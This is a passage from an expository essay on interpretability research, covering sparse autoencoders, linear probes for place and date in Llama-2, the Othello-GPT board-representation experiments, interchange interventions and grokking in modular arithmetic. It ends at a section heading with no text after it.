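The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the entries in z, so that only a few are active for any input. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Researchers hope that these directions match the features the network holds in superposition. They then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and name it, or use a language model to do this. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an autoencoder.

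In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored each autoencoder entry by having a language model explain it and then use the explanation to judge which highlighted words really activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

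Part of the explanation may be the structure of language itself. If word vectors are already sums of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are still active, but along new directions, so an autoencoder can find them even though the network has learned nothing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) criticized the method more directly. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Autoencoders explained 71% of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, the researchers fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to random. These versions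 scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and normal autoencoders scored 0.72.

One of these constraints is looser than it sounds. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that start, so it can still learn a lot. The experiment with known features doesn't have this weakness.

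Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the problem lies in the scores. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned. When they measured how many different words activate an entry, they found that entries in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. So autoencoders can pick up learned features, but a high average score is poor evidence that they have.

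Autoencoders are a particularly unreliable guide to whether a network's representation of a concept is fractured. If an autoencoder has five entries for one concept, the network may have split the concept, or the autoencoder may have had more entries than it needed. The results also vary with the autoencoder's settings and random starting weights, so the number of entries per concept partly depends on the autoencoder itself.

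### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known positive result from probing is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² on held-out places was 0.911. It was 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.746 for the dates of news headlines, but only 0.359 for places within New York City. Larger models did better throughout. A nonlinear probe raised R² for places worldwide only from 0.911 to 0.926, which supports the linear representation hypothesis for latitude and longitude.

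Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the model might have a separate direction for each country and no map at all. A probe could then learn each country's latitude during its own training and predict latitude by adding up the country directions, weighted by those latitudes. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the share of other places whose predicted position was closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place itself. This share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the countries were left out, where 0.5 is chance. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map.

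Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the test on word vectors, which summarise which words appear near each other in a large body of text and do not change with context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Simply guessing the average position of places in the same country scored 0.96. An R² of 0.91 for the whole world is therefore compatible with a rather poor map. When whole continents were left out of the probe's training data, the predictions from every representation were worse than a constant guess.

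The Wikipedia vectors had two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector was already matched to a specific place, whereas for Llama-2 the place had to be inferred from its name, and the vectors came from the same encyclopedia as the test. Llama-2-7B's median error was still lower, at about 760 km compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. The model's representations also contained more information about positions within countries than the ordinary probe recovered. Within countries, that probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with latitude, but the correlation rose to 0.55 when Barenholtz removed everything predictable from the country and fitted a new probe. The largest model he tested had 7 billion parameters.

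Word associations and maps may also be less opposed than this debate suggests. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that a method which compresses such counts will then give month m coordinates made of sines and cosines, beginning with

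(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

This puts the twelve months on a circle, and similar reasoning explains why a linear probe can recover dates and locations. The circle remains even when the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months, because the season also affects many other words. Text contains a map of sorts, and compressing the text's statistics can reproduce it. Decoding a map from a model therefore doesn't show that the model has gone beyond word statistics, though the model may still have a map even if word vectors give similar results.

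### One representation or several copies

Suppose the machine with separate addition rules for money and distances stores each result in a different unit, h₁ for money and h₂ for distances, with the unused unit at zero. A linear probe that computes h₁ + h₂ gives the correct sum every time, including on held-out problems. It also outperforms probes trained on random labels or on an untrained network. By these standards the machine has a perfect representation of sums, but the probe doesn't show that the machine represents sums of money and sums of distances separately.

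Training the probe on money alone and testing it on distances would catch this. During training h₂ is always zero, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives h₂ no weight and fails on every distance. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test by leaving one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training. For world places in the largest model, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, though the probe still predicted the order of release dates well. Different kinds of place seem to share directions for location, as we would expect if the model had structured understanding. But the probe could also pass this test if the shared directions encoded only which country a place is in, so what the model reuses may be fairly coarse.

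Evidence on spatial reasoning is mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) decoded object positions from descriptions and found evidence that the models represent space linearly. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that R² for spatial variables peaked at only 0.37–0.40 and dropped sharply in the final layers, and that the representations were not unified across tasks.

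Smolensky's scheme of roles and fillers allows a stricter test. If a sentence's activations are a sum of fillers bound to roles, the role and filler vectors determine how to read out the subject or the object, so there is no need to train a separate probe for each. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) constructs linear probes this way and finds that they can account for trained ones. That is better evidence of reusable parts than a high score from a probe trained on one position.

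Even a probe that transfers perfectly doesn't show whether the network itself uses the direction the probe found. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes with them. In a small test of this kind, Gurnee and Tegmark varied the activation of a single unit in Llama-2-7B that tracked release dates. The model's prediction for the decade of a famous song, film or book changed too.

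## Changing internal variables: the Othello experiments

Gurnee and Tegmark's edit shows that the unit they changed affects Llama-2's answers. To identify a unit's function, an experimenter also needs to predict what the output should become after the change, and can derive that prediction from a proposed algorithm.

### Swapping a value from one run into another

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a network on one input, the source, and saves an activation. She then runs the network on a second input, the base, replaces the same activation with the saved value, and lets the rest of the network finish. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this swap an interchange intervention and explain how it can test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

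In the base run, the machine that adds by columns computes 47 + 85 = 132, carrying 1 out of the units column. In the source run, it computes 12 + 31 = 43, carrying nothing. If a certain internal unit holds the carry, copying its value from the source run into the base run should change the base answer to 122. A machine that looks up sums in a table can't produce 122 this way, because its only internal variable is the number of the selected cell, and copying that gives 43. The test therefore distinguishes the two machines, even though they give the same answers to both sums.

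The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of inputs and makes the same swap in the algorithm each time. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (pairs for which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A score should be compared with a baseline, because a network can pass on some pairs without using the unit. If the base and the source both have the value 1, for example, the swap should change nothing.

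If the match holds for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Editing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and editing the algorithm:

translate(run(network with edit)) = run(algorithm with translated edit)

One variable of the algorithm may be spread across several units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a small network compares two inputs with the units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore depends on both units, and the experimenter has to swap both. In a large network, the variable may lie along directions that combine all the units. The experimenter then rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps a few of those, and rotates back. Distributed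 alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent, training it to make the swaps succeed.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

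Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, 512 activations per move in each layer, and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

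The model could not have memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and still only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong at least 25% of the time, so in this case the probe's accuracy came partly from what the network had learned in training.

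To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They picked one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. Then they ran gradient descent on the *activations*, keeping the probe's weights fixed, until the probe's output matched the altered board. They had to repeat the edit in five successive layers, because later layers also use information about earlier moves that the edit hasn't changed. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted both missing and wrongly included moves.

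Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors relative to the altered board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases the altered boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game leads to such a board, so the network can't have learned suitable replies to it as a whole. (It may still have met each short line of discs on it many times, which becomes important below.)

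These edits are not quite interchange interventions, since the new activations come from a probe and not from another game, but they also test whether a model uses the board that a probe can read from it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions. A one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it, but the model did not use that board to choose its moves. A four-layer model did use it, a difference that probing alone would not have shown.

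### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with about 75% when they were labelled black, white and empty. The earlier failure had looked like evidence that the network stored its board in a nonlinear form.

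Black normally moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. No weighted sum of "mine" and "is the turn odd?" can compute that, because the effect of one depends on the other. A network with a direction for "mine" will therefore look disorganized when a linear probe is trained to find "black". The disorder in the skull networks might also have come from looking along the wrong axes, but it remained after a check for this. The disorder in the Othello network disappeared when the probe was trained to find "mine" instead.

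Editing also became much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activations x in every layer:

x′ = x + αd

This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc, compared with slightly more for the gradient-based edit and 2.72 with no edit. They also found a direction for "this disc has just been flipped", and subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

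Later work has confirmed the basic result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the original network against stricter baselines. The linear probe that labels squares as mine, theirs or empty still closed 92% of the gap between a demanding baseline and the best possible score.

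However, the network doesn't pick its moves from its internal board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the legal moves were correct. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves were sometimes correct before the board was, and this happened more often as the game went on. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves anyway, so a cruder shortcut may be enough to find them. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

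### How the network works out the board

A programmer would keep a current board, apply the flipping rule after each move, and check the empty squares for legal moves, using one short routine for every square and direction. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar procedure inside Othello-GPT and instead found a large collection of local rules.

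One unit in an early layer implements this rule:

*If A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The rule is a sensible guess. The player who just took A4 is the opponent of the player to move. If that move trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, all three now belong to the opponent. But the player may have taken A4 to trap discs along a different line, leaving B4 and C4 unchanged. The rule still fires and gives the wrong answer, which later layers have to correct. Lin and colleagues saw the network's estimate for a square swing back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network combined the outputs of many fallible rules.

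The step from board to legal moves looked similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 units that each respond almost perfectly to a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such units covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard. When the researchers switched off one of these units in layers 3 to 6, the probability of its move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03 points. Other units fire according to how far the game has gone, which is also useful because corners are rarely playable early on.

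Lin and colleagues said they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules. Two of them later worked with Singh, Wen and colleagues on *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which measured how much of the network's behavior such rules explain. For every unit, they fitted a small decision tree, a flow chart of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. Replacing such units with their trees left the network's play largely intact, while deleting the units damaged it badly.

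Singh and colleagues then deleted only the units for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the move legal. The tenfold difference shows that the trees describe the units' function correctly. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept at least 1% of its former probability, so other mechanisms must support it. Roughly half of layer 5 has no simple description yet, and Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar, who found circuits for flipping discs that do not follow local rules.

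### Do many local rules count as structure?

Kumar and colleagues cite the Othello rules as a case of fracture. Some readers of the bag-of-heuristics post disagreed. One compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each gate makes a trivial check on a few digits, and no part looks like "the addition algorithm", but the circuit adds correctly by design. Any program laid out to run in parallel would look like a heap of unrelated checks. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the checks. If so, they might be a real algorithm in parallel form.

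That is a good test of the finished list, and a perfect set of flanking checks would pass it, because the rules of Othello are short. But passing it doesn't show that training found the short description. A network that learned each of the 1,036 patterns separately would end up with much the same list. The twenty million training games contain about 1.2 billion moves, each requiring at least one of the patterns, so the average pattern occurs more than a million times. Those games are a tiny fraction of all possible games, but they very probably include every pattern that makes a move legal.

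This weakens two results that seemed to favour a general rule. Removing a quarter of the game tree hardly affected play, but the remaining games would still have covered the same local patterns. Local rules would also work on impossible boards, since each rule depends on only a few squares. A better test would be to remove every game in which a particular diagonal makes H8 legal, and see whether the network still allowed the move. It would if it had learned a general flanking rule, but not if it needed a separate rule for that diagonal.

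The repeated flanking rules might also result from the network's design. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It can't finish computing the board after move 20 and feed it back into the first layer for move 21, because a later position can only read a finished board once its own computation has reached the final layers. Another reader made this point, and added that the network therefore has to work from half-finished boards that are probably right. A transformer reuses its weights for every move, but nothing makes it reuse them for every square. So the repeated rules are poor evidence that gradient descent tends to produce fractured representations.

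The model's representation of the board comes much closer to structured understanding than its representation of the flanking rule. Many units read from and write to the same description of the 64 squares, but the flanking rule, which is the same for every square, is fractured into hundreds of partial versions. These versions show little sign of entanglement, since switching off a pattern unit barely affects other squares.

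Two studies from 2026 examined how unified the board itself is. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, started from the 192 directions of the linear probes, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. These could be 192 unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues used Smolensky's scheme, with squares as roles and states as fillers, to build a probe that scores square s and state c as

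score = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and the matrix B is a linear function of the network's activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to about the same size with an ordinary method gave only 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board, a much higher share than for comparison probes trained on artificial activations.

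So the directions share parts, and "mine" on one square has something in common with "mine" on another. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself works with separate squares and states. They brought errors close to zero with their edits, but they chose the best edit strength for each test case, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would.

In the other study, *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested reuse more directly by training single networks on both standard Othello and a variant. One variant flips only the outermost of the trapped discs, and another deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe trained on standard Othello could edit the network's internal board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own probe. The structured picture predicts this result, which counts against the idea that a network builds a separate board for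 every new context.

A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the vocabulary, so that each word stood for a different square. The directions for the two games were then no more alike than random ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After one set was rotated to best match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned an abstract structure independent of the words. But two boards of the same shape along unrelated directions somewhat resemble the machine with one addition rule for money and another for distances. The network seems to have used one board for both games when the words stood for the same squares, and to have built a separate board for each when they didn't.

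The editing experiments don't settle how many representations of the board the model holds within one game either. Li and colleagues edited five layers and Nanda and colleagues edited all eight, so if later layers hold fresh copies of the board, the edits changed those too.

The quality of the board also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 110,000 championship games. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa's group found further problems in a network trained on championship games. The network can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the group replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network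 trained on random games did not have these problems.

Even that network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues added up this probability across *all* illegal moves, a stricter measure than checking only the top prediction, and found that the total rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. The rise might come from an accumulation of approximate rules, since a correct flanking rule would not get worse as the board fills up, but nobody has yet traced these late errors to particular rules.

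### A mapping that can match anything

An interchange intervention depends on the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers long ago faced the problem of which mappings to allow. On early accounts, a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes the system's states to the program's states. A series of "triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that, by this standard, far too many systems would count as running far too many programs.

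Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a modern version. They allow the mapping to be any reversible function, however convoluted, and assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- some activation in every layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
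- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task matches any such network perfectly on interchange interventions. Because the activations identify the input, a mapping can assign every combination of base and source values to an activation that happens to produce the required output. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, much as an oversized probe can learn to add.

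In practice, an algorithm can match a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a task with the same logic as the one Geiger and colleagues gave their small network, which is to decide whether x₁ and x₂ have the same relation, equal or unequal, as x₃ and x₄. With their most flexible mapping, the algorithm matched a network with random weights with over 80% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. It matched randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy, and it also matched trained models too small to do the task.

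The test becomes informative again if the mapping is restricted. A linear mapping, which in the standard method is no more than a rotation, can find a variable that is already laid out along some direction but has little power to compute a new one. With linear mappings, the score on the name task rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, so the test will miss any that it encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and admit that they have no formal argument for preferring linear mappings. They also suggest requiring the mapping to work on inputs it was not trained on. In their own experiment, a flexible mapping that had learned the name task did badly when the test used different names.

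*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear mapping can mislead, using the deliberately silly hypothesis that a language model makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one direction records gender g (−3 for "man", 3 for "woman") and plays no part in choosing the verb. Another direction, n, makes the verb singular if negative and plural if positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. In the "man" run, the sum g + n is −4 and the difference n − g is 2. Replacing that sum with the "woman" run's sum of 2, while keeping the difference unchanged, gives g = 0 and n = 2. The verb becomes plural because the swap has connected two directions that the network never connects.

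The same thing can happen with a sensible hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations could not find a variable for the carry in two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. Deleting the two dimensions it found reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently relied little on them, although another component could have compensated. A match under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a variable. The mapping should also be simple and work on new inputs, and removing the variable should hurt performance.

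The Othello edits are stronger than most on this point, because Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, not to make edits succeed. Edits along the directions it found then changed the model's predicted legal moves as the rules of Othello require.

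## How small networks go from memorising to a general rule

Othello-GPT's training data probably contained every local pattern it needed, so its success couldn't show whether gradient descent finds rules that generalise beyond the training examples. Small arithmetic tasks are a better test because an experimenter can list every possible problem, withhold half of them from training, and check whether the network can solve those. For one such task, researchers have also worked out the algorithm the network learned and tracked how it developed during training.

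### A long delay

Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 steps, the network got nearly all the training problems right. Its accuracy on the other half, the validation problems, barely rose above chance until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, normally a reason to stop training, and then began to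 fall again. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The network did not generalise on every task. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the problems. But it did generalise on a hybrid task, dividing if y is odd and subtracting if y is even.

The delay between memorising and generalising is, on its own, weak evidence of what a network has learned. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in much simpler methods, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could produce the delay on image and language tasks and remove it on arithmetic. Finding out whether a network has learned a general rule requires examining its internal computations.

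### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for adding numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its algorithm places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

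For inputs a and b, the network first produces cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It then multiplies and combines these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

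The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The first formula gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. At frequency 2, each unit is a turn of 144°. The scores are:

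| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. This matters more with 113 possible answers, because at any single frequency the runner-up scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding several frequencies widens the gap. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

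Interventions support this account. Nanda and colleagues approximated 433 of the network's 512 hidden units, each with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing the units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies made the network do worse than uniform guessing. The formulas are also much more constrained than the flexible mappings that can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

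This network does very well by the standard of structured understanding. It uses the same mechanism for every pair of numbers, including the 70% left out of training. The mechanism works at five frequencies, but every sum uses all five, so they are not separate addition rules for different contexts.

A network can solve multiplication and division in the same way. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 3 = 3¹ and 5 = 3⁵, dividing 3 by 5 means subtracting the exponents, 1 − 5 = −4. The exponents repeat every six steps, so the answer is 3² = 2. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication uses exponents in this way. Earlier researchers had seen a dense mixture of frequencies and suspected a less interpretable algorithm, but the mixture became sparse when the analysis used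 frequencies suited to multiplication. Describing Othello pieces as "mine" and "yours" similarly revealed structure that another description had hidden.

### What happened before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. The *restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except the five key frequencies, so it falls as the rule becomes usable. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training problems after deleting only those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

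For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. From then until epoch 9,400, its training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rule, but its memorised answers still hurt its performance on new problems. The test loss dropped suddenly only when the network discarded those answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

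The skull network was disorderly inside despite its perfect output. This network, by contrast, did poorly on tests for thousands of epochs while a general rule was already largely in place. The two measures can't predict when an unfamiliar network will generalise, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks reach the same accuracy with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one position in the input draw on others. When they held attention constant, the network could no longer easily multiply values from the two inputs, and it learned another algorithm, the Pizza.

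The Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. The resulting score for an answer c is

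|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint exactly at the centre.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the network with fixed attention has this weakness. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the next, so combining the circles reduces the errors. The method is general, but part of its accuracy comes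 from combining several flawed copies, which makes it more of a patchwork than the Clock.

The best-understood example of structured learning, in which a network arranges the numbers in clean circles, comes from a minority of the networks that solve the task. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, 34% met the paper's strict standard for clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. These networks may be equally well organised, but the paper leaves their algorithms for later work.

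### Why the rule sometimes wins

Memorising takes additional weight for each additional example, while a general rule needs the same amount however many examples it covers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes modular addition as a competition between these two kinds of mechanism. Weight decay should favour the rule, because this mild penalty shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and weights persist only if they keep reducing the loss.

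Weight decay helps. When Power and colleagues taught a network to combine rearrangements of five objects, it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). But the million-step division run used no weight decay and generalised anyway. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network without attention. It generalised after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and 13,400 with fairly strong weight decay. Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking, according to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026).

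The amount of data matters at least as much. In the task with five objects, when the training set held 25–30% of the problems, each percentage point removed made the network take 40–50% longer to generalise. Cutting the share from 30% to 25% would therefore make generalising take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, networks generalise with hardly any delay.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to find the point at which a model can't memorise any more data. They first trained models on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to store. However much data they were trained on, GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 sequences.

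They then turned to real text, and measured memorisation as the number of bits a model saved in encoding a training passage, compared with a reference model trained on far more text. If the reference model needs 100 bits and the model being tested needs 70, the model being tested has memorised 30 bits. Models memorised small datasets. As the dataset approached their capacity, their predictions of new text got worse, and once it exceeded their capacity, the predictions improved rapidly. One explanation in the paper is that a model that can't store each example separately is "forced to share information between datapoints".

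Morris and colleagues call this transition grokking, although they compare models trained on different amounts of data, not one model at different times. The transition is also weaker evidence of structure than it seems. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens and can't have memorised most of its training text. But it could have learned a collection of partial rules rather than a general one, because partial rules also share information between examples and need far less room than a lookup table.

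A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data may still learn the general rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small models often had room to memorise the problems but found the rule first, so they showed no delay between fitting the training problems and solving new ones. Larger models memorised faster. By the paper's fitted curve, memorising takes about 3,100 epochs when the data fills half of a model's capacity, and about 37 when it fills a tenth. Making a network bigger without adding data therefore makes it more likely to memorise first. The delay was less consistent with larger primes, which produce more problems. At 197 and 199, every model size had at least one run out of ten without it.

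### Training a network to be compressible

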